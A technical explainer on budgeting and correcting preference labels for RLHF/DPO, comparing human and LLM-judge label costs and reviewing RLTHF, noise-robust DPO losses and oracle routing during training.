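As of 2026, a human preference label typically costs $1 or more, and sometimes over $10, according to Lambert's regularly updated textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Researchers have often paid less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with each pair taking 10 seconds to 5 minutes. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made 2,000 comparisons for $720, or $0.36 each. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* put the price of a human label for the Reddit summaries at $0.67, based on a commercial rate of $0.11 per 50 words.

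Short, simple items are cheaper still to label. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a label for a TikTok comment cost $0.083 from a human and $0.001 from GPT-5.2. These prices are a poor guide to the cost of comparing two long answers about medication.

At $1 per comparison, having people label the 20,000 flagged pairs would cost $20,000. Even if they never made a mistake, they would be only 38 points more accurate than the judge, so each net correction would cost $2.63, about seven times the model's price. The price difference isn't always this large. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports £0.41 per example (about $0.55) for labels from three crowd workers, and estimates $0.36 for one expensive commercial model using 10,000 tokens.

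Quoted prices also leave out the labels that developers throw away. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and language models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowd workers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers disregarded 23 of the 41 workers, mostly for inattention or poor work. They still had to pay all 41, so the price per 100 usable examples was $93.33, compared with $68.75 for carefully recruited students.

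The crowd was still cheaper per correct answer, at $59.82 per 100 against $85.13 for the students. These figures imply accuracies of about 69% and 81%. But a developer who is relabelling already has the judge's correct answers and benefits only from additional ones. If the two groups kept these accuracies on pairs where the judge is right 62% of the time, a net correction would cost about $6.30 from the crowd, even at its nominal price, and $3.70 from the students.

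### Better labels or more pairs

The developer could instead spend the money on more pairs labelled by the judge. Whether that works depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

The simplest case is random flips, where every label has the same chance e of being reversed. Suppose a share P of people prefer response A. *ROPO* (2024) shows that DPO trained on such labels learns the preference

P_learned = P + (1 − 2P)e,

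which rearranges to

P_learned − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½).

If 90% of people prefer A, an error rate of 18% lowers the learned preference for A to 0.76, and an error rate of 38% lowers it to 0.60. The policy still favours the right response in both cases, but an error rate of e shrinks the signal, which is the preference's margin over 0.5, to (1 − 2e) times its original size. The noise in each label stays roughly the same, and averaging over n labels reduces it by a factor of √n. Detecting the weaker signal equally clearly therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

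Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a bound with this form. They change the DPO loss so that random flips cancel out on average:

loss = [(1 − e) × L(label as given) − e × L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e),

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. At e = 0.38, each label counts 2.58 times as given and −1.58 times reversed. The average is right, but any single label now has a much larger effect, which is why noisy labels need more data. The gap between the trained policy's reward and the best possible reward is then at most of the order of

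[1 / (1 − 2e)] × √(d / n),

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of pairs. Keeping the bound fixed requires n to grow as 1/(1 − 2e)². The proof assumes that the flip rate is known, that the starting policy's responses cover the relevant possibilities, and that the policy is log-linear, which for a language model roughly means training only its last layer.

On the flagged pairs, the oracle's labels are 82% accurate and the judge's are 62% accurate. If e is the error rate, 1 − 2e is 0.64 for the oracle and 0.24 for the judge. The square of 0.64/0.24 is 7.1, so one pair labelled by the oracle is worth about seven labelled by the judge.

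If the judge's errors were random, buying more judge labels would usually be better value than buying oracle labels. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* assumes $0.05 to $0.25 per million tokens for a model that researchers run themselves. Suppose a new pair takes 1,400 tokens to generate and the judge reads it in both orders, at 2,000 tokens each. At the higher rate, each new pair costs about $0.0014, so one oracle label costs about as much as 55 new pairs. Matching 20,000 oracle labels would take about 122,000 extra pairs of the flagged kind, which would cost roughly $170 instead of $1,520. However, the developer would need enough suitable prompts, and training would take longer with more than twice as many pairs.

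Experiments with artificially flipped labels also suggest that random errors do limited damage. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), the performance of reward models across several datasets and model sizes stayed about the same until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. The judge in the example is wrong on 19.6% of all pairs, well below that range.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found more sensitivity to label errors in an experiment with 40,000 labels and error rates from 5% to 38%. As errors increased, Bradley–Terry reward models lost more performance than models trained as ordinary classifiers, and they performed better only when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. The errors there were more common on close pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues likewise report a significant drop for ordinary DPO when noise is high. Random errors therefore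 reduce performance, but a developer can often compensate by collecting more labels.

### Errors that more judge labels repeat

If a judge prefers long answers, labelling another 100,000 pairs with it will reinforce that preference in the policy, including where the shorter answer is better.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the judge favours longer answers. Suppose the longer answer is better in 10,000 of the 20,000 flagged pairs, and the judge is right on 94% of them. In the other 10,000, the shorter answer is better, and the judge is right on 30%. Its average accuracy is still 62%, but more of its labels would train the policy to choose the longer answer in both groups. The formula for random flips requires the error rate e to be below one half, so it doesn't apply to the second group. Squaring 1 − 2e would make a judge that is right 30% of the time look as useful as one that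 is right 70% of the time.

Oracle labels are worth their price on the flagged pairs with a shorter correct answer. If the oracle is right on 82% of both these pairs and the other flagged pairs, it is 52 points more accurate than the judge on the first group and 12 points less accurate on the second. Relabelling all the flagged pairs costs $1,520 and removes a net 4,000 errors. Relabelling only the first group would cost $760, or $0.15 per net correction, and remove a net 5,200.

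The developer can first relabel the pairs where the judge chose the longer response, since finding them doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The judge chose the longer response in 16,400 of the flagged pairs, and was right in 9,400 and wrong in 7,000. If the oracle's accuracy doesn't depend on the judge's verdict, it would keep 7,708 of the right labels and fix 5,740 of the wrong ones. That is a net gain of 4,048 correct labels for $1,246, or about $0.31 each. Relabelling the remaining 3,600 pairs would cost $274 and make the labels slightly worse.

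*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tested how to split a budget between weak labels from a small model and high-quality labels that cost ten times as much. The tasks were classification rather than preference comparisons, and a larger model trained on the weak labels first, then on the high-quality ones. With budgets up to $64, buying as many weak labels as possible worked best. At $256–512, the best mix was many weak labels and some high-quality ones, and from $1,024 it was best to buy only high-quality labels. More weak labels eventually stop helping because the model has already learned what it can from them, including their mistakes. The dollar thresholds depend on the assumed prices and won't carry over to preference pairs, where the price ratio may be far greater than ten.

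### Label accuracy is not the final product

Correcting labels is only useful if it improves the policy, and it doesn't always do so. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook.

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used two labellers to score the same kind of responses, built DPO pairs from the scores and trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on each set. A 27-billion-parameter reward model had 94.3% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 84.0% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general model. Yet the policy trained on Llama's labels scored 1.4 points higher on average and did better on every benchmark tested. A developer who chose the labeller by RewardBench accuracy would have relabelled Llama's pairs with the reward model and made the policy worse. RewardBench accuracy was probably a poor measure of accuracy on these responses,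 so the result doesn't show that more accurate labels are harmful. It is another reason to measure a_J and a_O on the routed pairs.

Using more compute for each label didn't help either. Llama labelled the responses under six prompts. Scoring one response at a time, with no explanation, gave the best policy, with an average score of 43.5. Basic pairwise comparison gave 41.5, and pairwise comparison with detailed guidelines and explanations gave 40.3. For four responses to a prompt, separate scoring takes 4 runs, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 12. At least with that model, the method that gave the best policy also took the least compute. In the LunarLander experiments described earlier, ranking beat scoring, so a developer should try both on a small sample before committing to the longer prompt.

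The choice of training pairs may matter as much as who labels them. In the same study, better scoring added 1.8 points to the average, choosing prompts on which different models' responses got similar scores added 1.1, and choosing better response pairs added 2.5. The better pairs had two good responses whose scores differed moderately. A developer with a fixed budget should compare the price of oracle labels with the price of improving the pairs.

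### When to stop buying

To set the budget, the developer has to decide what a net correction is worth. Call this V. If they would pay $5,000 to raise the accuracy of 100,000 labels by 5 points, then V is $1. A small training run with and without the oracle's labels gives a better basis for V than a guess. The rule is then to keep buying labels for the highest-ranked remaining pairs as long as

a_O − a_J > c_O / V.

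If V is $1 and a label costs $0.076, relabelling a pair is worthwhile only when the gap exceeds 7.6 points. That justifies relabelling the flagged pairs, where the gap is 20 points, but not the other 80,000, where it is 5 points. The batch discount lowers the threshold to 3.8 points, which makes relabelling every pair worthwhile.

This rule uses the gap for the next pairs to be bought, not the average gap for all the pairs bought so far. Over all 100,000 pairs, the average gap is 8 points, just above the threshold of 7.6, so a developer who relied on the average would spend $6,080 on pairs that fail the test.

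One can rank the pairs, buy labels in batches, and repeat the test on disagreements for each batch. If an expert charges $10 a pair and has to settle 60 disagreements, each test costs $600. That is reasonable for a $1,520 order but more than the $380 price of a 5,000-pair batch, so a few large batches are better than many small ones. A sample of 200 pairs is too small to tell a gap of 5 points from one of 8.

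Judge-only labelling is clearly better when the oracle is only slightly more accurate than the judge. If a developer has already improved the judge, a general model may be only 2 or 3 points better on the flagged pairs, and with a 2-point gap, each net correction costs $3.80.

It is also the better choice when most of the flagged pairs are near ties. Suppose the oracle is 20 points better on pairs with a clear winner, but 70% of the flagged pairs have no clear winner. The average gap then shrinks to 6 points, and the price of a net correction rises to $1.27. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) changes the training loss to tolerate uncertain preferences, which is probably a better use of effort on near ties than relabelling them.

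Waiting for labels also costs money, and can cost more than the labels themselves. If a verdict takes 30 seconds and the developer runs 100 requests at a time, a model needs a little over three hours to label the 20,000 flagged pairs in both orders. If training has to wait and idle hardware costs $5,000 a day, this adds about $700 to the $1,520 bill. People in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* took one to two hours per 100 examples. At that speed, ten people working eight hours a day would need three to five days, and the idle hardware could cost as much as the human labels.

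Commercial labelling can take much longer. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers have to book mathematics and programming work weeks ahead, and they often discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of quality problems. By the time the good labels arrive, the policy may no longer write the kind of responses that people compared. A developer who can't wait might do better to have the judge label fresh responses now and save the human labels for testing the judge.

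## Relabelling a fixed preference dataset

Slow labelling does less damage when all the pairs exist before training starts, because the responses stay the same while people label them. A fixed dataset also lets the developer look for labels that are inconsistent with the rest. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a full procedure, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. It uses a general-purpose language model as the judge and people as the oracle.

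### How RLTHF finds doubtful labels

1. **Label.** GPT-4o, or the cheaper GPT-4o mini, picks the better response in every pair, using a short description of the task and its criteria.
2. **Train.** An 8-billion-parameter reward model learns from those labels.
3. **Rank.** The reward model scores the pairs it has just trained on. Each pair gets Δ = r(labelled winner) − r(labelled loser), and sorting the pairs from the highest Δ to the lowest gives the reward-distribution curve.
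4. **Divide.** Two sharp changes in the curve's slope mark the elbow, near the top, and the knee, near the bottom. The reflection point is the place where Δ equals minus its value at the elbow.
5. **Correct.** The procedure flips the labels below the reflection point without asking anyone. People label pairs starting from that point and working back up towards the knee.
6. **Repeat.** A new reward model trains on the human labels and the most trustworthy of the judge's labels, and the ranking starts again.
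7. **Relabel.** After the last round, the final reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO.

Ranking can expose errors because a reward model learns patterns shared by many labels more easily than exceptions. If the judge usually preferred accurate summaries but once chose one with an invented detail, the reward model will probably penalise that detail and give the pair a small or negative Δ.

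With invented values of 2.0 at the elbow and 0.5 at the knee, the curve divides like this:

| Δ | Position | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2.0 | Before the elbow | Keep the judge's label |
| 0.5 to 2.0 | Elbow to knee | Keep some labels and leave the rest out of this round |
| −2.0 to 0.5 | Knee to reflection point | People label as many as the budget allows, starting near −2.0 |
| Below −2.0 | Beyond the reflection point | Flip the judge's label |

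The reason for the reflection point is that a Δ of −2.0 should be about as strong a sign of a wrong label as a Δ of 2.0 is of a right one. Pairs left out of training in one round are ranked again in the next.

The **back-off ratio**, one of two settings that control what the next reward model learns from, sets how far above the knee a pair must be before the judge's label counts as trustworthy. A high ratio gives cleaner data but leaves out more kinds of pair. Xu and colleagues used 60% for three rounds, then 40%, 20% and 10%, because they thought early data needed more cleaning.

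The **amplification ratio** is the number of times each human-labelled pair appears in the training data, normally four. Without this repetition, the judge's far more numerous labels could outweigh the human ones.

The procedure runs on a random quarter of the dataset. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 161,000 pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness, that is about 40,000 pairs. In each round, people label 4% of the quarter, or about 1,600 pairs, which amplification turns into 6,400 training examples. After six rounds, people have labelled 24% of the quarter, or 6% of the full dataset. A developer with a small dataset may need to label more than 6% of it, because using an eighth of the data instead of a quarter limited how accurate the reward model could become.

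### What the human labels added

Xu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, which has 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 74.7 | 78.8 |
| RLTHF, with human labels for 6% (HH-RLHF) or 7% (TL;DR) | 89.6 | 88.0 |
| New reward model trained on the relabelled full dataset | 91.8 | 89.6 |

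With 6% human labels on HH-RLHF, RLTHF raised accuracy by 14.9 points, which was 15.9 times as much per label as mixing in randomly chosen human labels. That ratio suggests that the random labels added a little under 1 point. The quality of the judge mattered little once 10% of the labels were human. GPT-4o mini started 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 behind on TL;DR, but both gaps then shrank to less than half a point.

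They then used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained policy's responses with those of the same model before DPO, so a policy that had learned nothing would score about 50%.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF, GPT-4o as judge | TL;DR, GPT-4o as judge | TL;DR, GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 49.2 | 59.2 | 56.4 |
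| Judge plus random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 | 57.5 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| All human | 55.7 | 60.2 | 60.2 |

RLTHF beat judge-only labelling by 8.9, 3.1 and 6.0 points, and all-human labelling by 2.4, 2.1 and 2.2 points. Each win rate comes from 4,000 prompts, so the difference between two of them has a margin of error of roughly 2 points, or slightly less if the policies tend to win on the same prompts. The lead over all-human labelling is close to that margin, which doesn't include variation between training runs.

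### The ablation

The ablation used GPT-4o mini as the judge and kept back-off at 60%. The table gives the reward model's percentage accuracy before any human labels and after five rounds, when people had labelled 5% of the full dataset.

| Version | HH-RLHF, start | HH-RLHF, round 5 | TL;DR, start | TL;DR, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.0 | 75.7 | 74.7 | 75.2 |
| Human labels, no amplification or back-off | 75.0 | 75.8 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
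| Full method | 75.0 | 87.7 | 74.7 | 83.7 |

On HH-RLHF, about 8,000 human labels without amplification and back-off improved on the version with no human labels by only 0.1 points. This is odd because, if the judge had been wrong on half of the selected pairs, correcting them would have raised label accuracy in the quarter by about 10 points, which should have helped the reward model. According to the paper, the judge's remaining errors outweighed the corrections and also made the next round's selection worse. The experiment is worth repeating before building a pipeline on it, but it suggests checking whether corrected labels change the trained model at all.

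Back-off probably helps more than amplification. In a separate test with back-off, reward models without amplification improved more slowly at first but did better in later rounds. Repeating each human label eight times was too much. Spreading the labels over several rounds was up to 4.2 points better than collecting them all at once. Smaller batches gave no clear further benefit, and Xu and colleagues recommend about two rounds.

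These experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from targeting, because the random baseline mixed human labels into the judge's without the cleaning and repetition that the full method relies on. They didn't test human labels on randomly chosen pairs with amplification and back-off. If that version also reached about 85%, selecting the right pairs would matter less than the method's name implies.

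### Where the "human" labels came from

Xu and colleagues used the existing human labels in HH-RLHF and TL;DR instead of collecting new ones, and an appendix explains that they corrected these labels automatically. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then flipped every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of them on HH-RLHF and 20% on TL;DR. The resulting labels served as the ground truth in all the experiments.

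After that correction, every training label agrees with the reward model by construction, so the oracle is closer to a simulated one than to a group of annotators. The correction also makes the task easier, because another reward model is trained to reproduce labels that are already consistent with a reward model.

The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to agreement with the people who labelled the datasets. If the HH-RLHF test set has the same 25% of flipped labels, a labeller with 89.6% accuracy could agree with anywhere from 65% to 85% of the original labels, or about 70% if its errors were unrelated to the flips.

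The reason given for flipping is reasonable. Mistakes by the original annotators end up in the same part of the curve as the pairs RLTHF sends to people, so wrong labels would have spread through later rounds. Flipping also improved the policy's win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. But without flipping, the original human labels beat GPT-4o's by only 1.8 points on HH-RLHF and 0.2 on TL;DR, both within the margin of error.

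A developer who hires annotators will get some wrong labels, and probably more than average on pairs chosen for being difficult. If annotators were right on 80% of the 1,600 pairs in the first round, 320 labels would be wrong, and amplification would turn them into 1,280 training examples. The experiments don't test how the method performs with such errors.

### Did RLTHF beat all-human labels?

Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement over all-human labels to cleaner data. They argue that human labels contain noise and biases that concentrate around the knee, and that even the final back-off ratio of 10% keeps much of that noise and bias out of the reward model's training.

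The all-human policy was trained on the flipped labels, which the study defines as correct. RLTHF's labels probably contradict about a tenth of them, judging by its test accuracy, yet its policy did slightly better. Either that lead is due to chance, or the ground truth contains errors that affect the policy's performance.

The ground truth may well be wrong in places. A reward model partly memorises the labels it trains on, including mistaken ones, so it would have left some mistakes unflipped. RLTHF's final reward model trained on only a quarter of the pairs, so it couldn't have memorised the labels on the rest. That could explain the lead even if back-off contributed nothing. To separate the two explanations, one could train reward models on a random quarter of the original human labels, with and without back-off, and use each to relabel the full dataset.

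### Conflict is not the same as unfamiliarity

RLTHF looks for labels that conflict with the rest of the dataset. An OOD pair often has such a label, because a judge tends to make scattered mistakes on unfamiliar material, and these are hard for a reward model to fit. But a judge can also make consistent mistakes.

Suppose the judge prefers the longer program in every pair about sorting, even when the longer one has a bug. The reward model learns the same preference and gives these pairs a high Δ. RLTHF then treats their labels as the most trustworthy and keeps them. If the judge instead chooses the short, correct program once, the reward model may give that pair a Δ so low that RLTHF flips that correct label.

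RLTHF checks the trusted region by having people label a sample from the top of the curve, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 161 pairs on HH-RLHF. A bias that affects 2% of pairs would appear in about three of them, too few to notice. The check can catch a judge that gets the whole task wrong, but finding a consistent error on one kind of unfamiliar pair takes a larger random sample or a distance score.

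### Dropping and flipping

A developer can also leave the oracle out and drop the doubtful pairs or flip their labels. The choice depends on how often those labels are wrong. For every 100 of the flagged pairs in the earlier cost example, where the judge was right on 62% and the oracle on 82%, the four options give:

| Treatment | Right labels | Wrong labels | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
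| Keep the judge's label | 62 | 38 | 24 |
| Flip it | 38 | 62 | −24 |
| Drop the pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the oracle's label | 82 | 18 | 64 |

Flipping labels helps only when more than half of them are wrong. If the errors are random, even dropping the pairs is worse than keeping them. Dropping pairs makes more sense when the errors share a bias or the pairs are near ties.

The best reported case for dropping pairs is RAPPO, from *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026). It changes the DPO loss to filter out the hardest and most ambiguous pairs, which can otherwise dominate training when the reference policy is poorly aligned with human preferences. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, RAPPO scored 0.693 on helpfulness, 34.8% more than DPO, and 0.357 on harmlessness, 21.0% less. If these are relative changes, DPO scored about 0.51 and 0.45. The lower harmlessness score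 is an improvement only if lower means less harm, which seems to be the intention.

*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, favours removing doubtful pairs over flipping them and finds that small, clean datasets can beat larger, noisier ones. It has no ground-truth labels, so it ranks the methods by the quality of the models trained on the cleaned data. An experiment in RLTHF's appendix is a partial counterexample, since flipping pairs raised the win rate on HH-RLHF by 4.7 points without new labels. The experiment didn't test dropping the same pairs, which might have done even better.

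Dropping doubtful pairs is a particular problem when they are out-of-distribution. If most of them are about programming, dropping them leaves the policy with little feedback on programming. Labelling them with the oracle instead keeps them in the dataset.

### Correcting doubtful labels in the loss

Robust losses keep every pair but change how much each one affects training. Ordinary DPO weights a pair's update by 1 − p, where p is the probability, computed from the policy's reward difference, that the labelled winner is preferred.

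Two older variants assume that every label has the same chance ε of being flipped. The first, cDPO, trains on softened labels, which lowers the weight to 1 − p − ε. The second, usually called rDPO, is the corrected loss by Chowdhury and colleagues from the section on costs. It raises the weight to 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values of ε from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most human annotation. A judge's error rate on selected pairs can be much higher, and it varies from pair to pair.

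FA-DPO, introduced by Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimates a separate ε for each pair. The loss is

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)],

which gives the pair a weight of

(1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε].

The next table applies these formulas to a label that the policy contradicts (p = 0.1) and one that it supports (p = 0.9). A negative weight moves the policy towards the labelled loser.

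| Loss | ε | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| cDPO | 0.3 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| rDPO | 0.3 | 1.65 | 0.85 |
| FA-DPO | 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| FA-DPO | 0.8 | −0.07 | −0.21 |

With FA-DPO, a label has almost no effect if it is probably wrong and the policy contradicts it. At ε = 0.5 the weight is zero, so the loss drops the pair. Above 0.5, the loss reverses the label.

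FA-DPO estimates ε with a logistic regression on the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy and the policy's reward margin. Training alternates between this model and the policy. The main experiment flipped labels according to another logistic model and trained a 1-billion-parameter policy on the result. The table gives win rates on HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's dataset with a large quality gap between the two responses in each pair.

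| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 87.0 | 30.0 | 26.9 |
| cDPO | 88.4 | 62.3 | 49.1 |
| rDPO | 77.3 | 53.6 | 54.1 |
| FA-DPO | 88.7 | 82.9 | 78.6 |

An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped showed a smaller gain, from 56.1% with DPO to 68.5% with FA-DPO.

These conditions are close to ideal for the method because a logistic model created the errors and the method uses another to detect them, although the second could use only the length features. Without added flips, FA-DPO and DPO had nearly equal win rates on UltraFeedback (66.9% and 67.0%), but FA-DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs was nearly 5 points higher. The win rates are also noisy, as DPO's on UltraFeedback was higher with 40% of labels flipped (64.4%) than with 20% (56.4%).

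Such a model also cannot tell from the labels alone whether most of them are right. Replacing p by 1 − p and ε by 1 − ε leaves FA-DPO's loss unchanged. If a dataset's labels favour longer programs, FA-DPO can fit them equally well by assuming that longer programs are better and most labels are right, or that shorter programs are better and most labels are wrong. FA-DPO relies on the policy learning the correct pattern early in training, and its convergence proof assumes an accurate policy or reward model. A few oracle labels on those pairs would show directly which explanation is correct.

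### Capping the influence of single pairs

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits how much any pair can distort an update. After the first 30% of training, it looks for pairs where the policy prefers the labelled loser and, for the worst of these, mixes the ordinary DPO loss with the loss for the reversed label. If w is the share given to the reversed label, the update's weight becomes 1 − p − w, so this is cDPO with a different ε for each pair. A budget caps the average w over each batch. With a budget of 5%, for example, the values of w in a batch of 64 pairs can add up to at most 3.2.

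The method also lowers the highest losses in the batch part of the way towards a threshold, so difficult pairs still contribute but can't dominate.

The table shows results on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set for policies trained on the dataset's 26,900 pairs. GPT-4.1 mini judged the win rates. Attack success is the percentage of responses that the safety classifier MD-Judge classified as unsafe, so lower is better.

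| Loss | Llama-3-8B, win rate | Llama-3-8B, attack success | Qwen2.5-7B, win rate | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69.2 | 26.6 | 75.8 | 20.6 |
| cDPO | 59.5 | 37.9 | 67.7 | 31.8 |
| rDPO | 82.1 | 6.6 | 82.7 | 4.5 |
| Dr.DPO | 82.5 | 4.4 | 88.9 | 2.0 |
| CompassDPO | 84.0 | 4.5 | 90.2 | 1.6 |

CompassDPO improves on DPO by a large margin without new labels. Dr.DPO, an older method that combines DPO with distributionally robust optimization, already achieved most of this gain. Across the four base models tested, CompassDPO's win rate was 1.3 to 2.5 points higher than Dr.DPO's.

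Tolerance of wrong labels may not explain the improvement. Both cDPO and rDPO assume random flips, but cDPO weakens the updates and rDPO strengthens them. On attack success, cDPO did worse than DPO with all four base models, while rDPO did better with three. Ordinary DPO may have made updates that were too weak on this dataset. In that case, a robust loss could improve results even where the labels are correct, and the improvement wouldn't show that the loss had dealt with the judge's errors.

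### Robust optimization under distribution shift

Distributionally robust optimization trains for the worst plausible mixture of the data instead of the average. In practice it gives more weight to pairs with high losses, which is risky when some of the losses are high because the labels are wrong. DoRA, by Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, tries to avoid this by first multiplying each loss by a factor h, which is higher when the responses resemble those that people prefer. The loss for a batch is

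λ log[average of exp(h × loss / λ)],

with λ = 1 in the experiments. Take a batch of two pairs with losses of 3.0 and 0.5. If h is 1 for both, the first pair gets 92% of the weight. If its h falls to 0.2, because its responses look unlike the preferred ones, its share drops to 18%.

On HH-RLHF, a Llama policy trained with DoRA had a win rate of 75.4%, compared with 74.2% for rDPO and 72.9% for DPO. With Mistral-7B, rDPO had the highest win rate at 77.8%, followed by DoRA at 75.4% and DPO at 74.8%. The reported error ranges are about 1 to 2 points, so most of these differences are uncertain.

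DoRA addresses response shift more directly than the other losses do, but h comes from classifiers trained to separate the chosen responses from the rest. If a judge chose those responses, the classifiers learn the judge's preferences, including any preference for padding. A developer could train the classifiers on oracle-labelled pairs instead.

### Comparing these methods with an oracle at equal cost

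None of these studies compares oracle labels with a robust loss at equal cost. RLTHF's baselines are judge-only, random human and all-human labels, each with ordinary DPO. The tests of FA-DPO, CompassDPO and DoRA compare different losses on the same labels, and RAPPO's main results are also comparisons with DPO. *Clean First, Align Later* leaves cleaning with human oversight to future work.

A fair test would start from the same judge-labelled dataset with and without an oracle. At $1 per label, labelling 6% of HH-RLHF would cost about $9,700, while a robust loss would cost almost nothing extra. The version without an oracle should therefore get the same $9,700 to spend on extra pairs or a better judge. Both versions also need real annotators to rate the final policies, because existing labels can't serve as both the oracle and the test.

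A developer can also combine the two approaches by having the oracle label a random sample, estimating the judge's error rate for each kind of pair, and using those rates as ε in FA-DPO's loss instead of guessing them from the responses' length. On the flagged pairs in the cost example, ε would be 0.38 for a judge's label and 0.18 for an oracle's. Where the policy has no preference yet (p = 0.5), FA-DPO's weight is (1 − 2ε)/2, which is 0.12 for the judge's label and 0.32 for the oracle's. Each oracle label would then count about 2.7 times as much as a judge's. This form of amplification is based on measured error rates and allows for the oracle's own mistakes.

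## Calling the oracle while a model is being trained

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses at every step, and these need labels before the next update. A developer can't sort the whole dataset first, as RLTHF does, because most of it doesn't exist yet. Correcting a label later doesn't help much, since the policy has already learned from it.

The main study of this case is by Xu and colleagues (not the RLTHF team), and it is the source of the distance score u described earlier. Their judge is an 8-billion-parameter pairwise model trained on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of human preferences. Their oracle is DeepSeek-R1, with no extra training for the task.

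### The routing rule

The judge reads each pair in both orders and averages the results, which gives a logit g and an uncertainty u. The developer fixes a threshold ū, and the reward difference for the pair is

- g / u, from the judge, if u ≤ ū;
- the oracle's verdict, converted to a number, if u > ū.

The oracle's instructions list six criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and safety. The oracle answers 1 or 2 to indicate the better response, or 0 if it can't tell which is better.

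A verdict like this shows which of the pair is better but not by how much, so it has to be converted to the judge's scale. The inverse of the sigmoid, log[p / (1 − p)], turns a probability into a reward difference. A tie has p = 0.5, which gives a difference of 0. In the derivation, a clear winner has a probability close to 1, but the training runs used a difference of 2, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.88. A probability of 0.99 would have given a difference of 4.6.

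This number sets how much an oracle label counts relative to a judge label. When it is 2, a judge label with a difference of 3 outweighs an oracle label. Xu and colleagues didn't compare 2 with other values.

### From reward differences to an update

The policy writes K = 4 responses to each prompt. Each response gets an advantage, which is its average reward difference from the other responses in the group:

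A_i = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ d_ij, summed over the other responses j.

The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with a small KL penalty. The formula uses only differences, so it works with a pairwise judge that never scores responses individually.

Suppose the judge puts response A ahead of B by 0.6, of C by 1.2 and of D by 0.3. It also puts B ahead of C by 0.6, D ahead of B by 0.3 and D ahead of C by 0.9. The pair A and D has a high u, so it goes to the oracle, which prefers D. The difference between A and D changes from 0.3 to −2.

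| Response | Advantage, judge only | Advantage with the oracle's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| B | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| C | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| D | 0.30 | 1.07 |

A single verdict has turned A from the response the update favours most into one it slightly discourages. No set of scores fits all six differences any more, because the judge's other labels still imply that A is better than D, but the differences can be averaged even when they are inconsistent.

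Four responses form six pairs, which require 12 runs of the judge and up to six calls to the oracle. Each routed pair is sent to the oracle once, in only one order, so any order bias goes into the update. Randomising the order would at least stop that bias from favouring the same responses each time.

### Accuracy on two benchmarks

Xu and colleagues first tested the rule on RewardBench and RM-Bench, without training a policy. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs. RM-Bench has 11,943, built from 1,327 prompts with three good and three bad responses each, and its designers chose the responses to expose a bias towards style. The baseline sent the same number of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 but selected them at random.

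The table gives percentage accuracy against the benchmarks' own labels. The gap between the judge alone and the oracle alone is 5.0 points on RewardBench and 20.1 on RM-Bench.

| Benchmark | Pairs routed | Routed by u | Routed at random | Share of gap closed by u | Share closed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 | – | – |
| | 1.9% | 88.0 | 87.2 | 14% | −2% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 38% | 4% |
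| | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 66% | 18% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 86% | 36% |
| | 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 | 100% | 100% |
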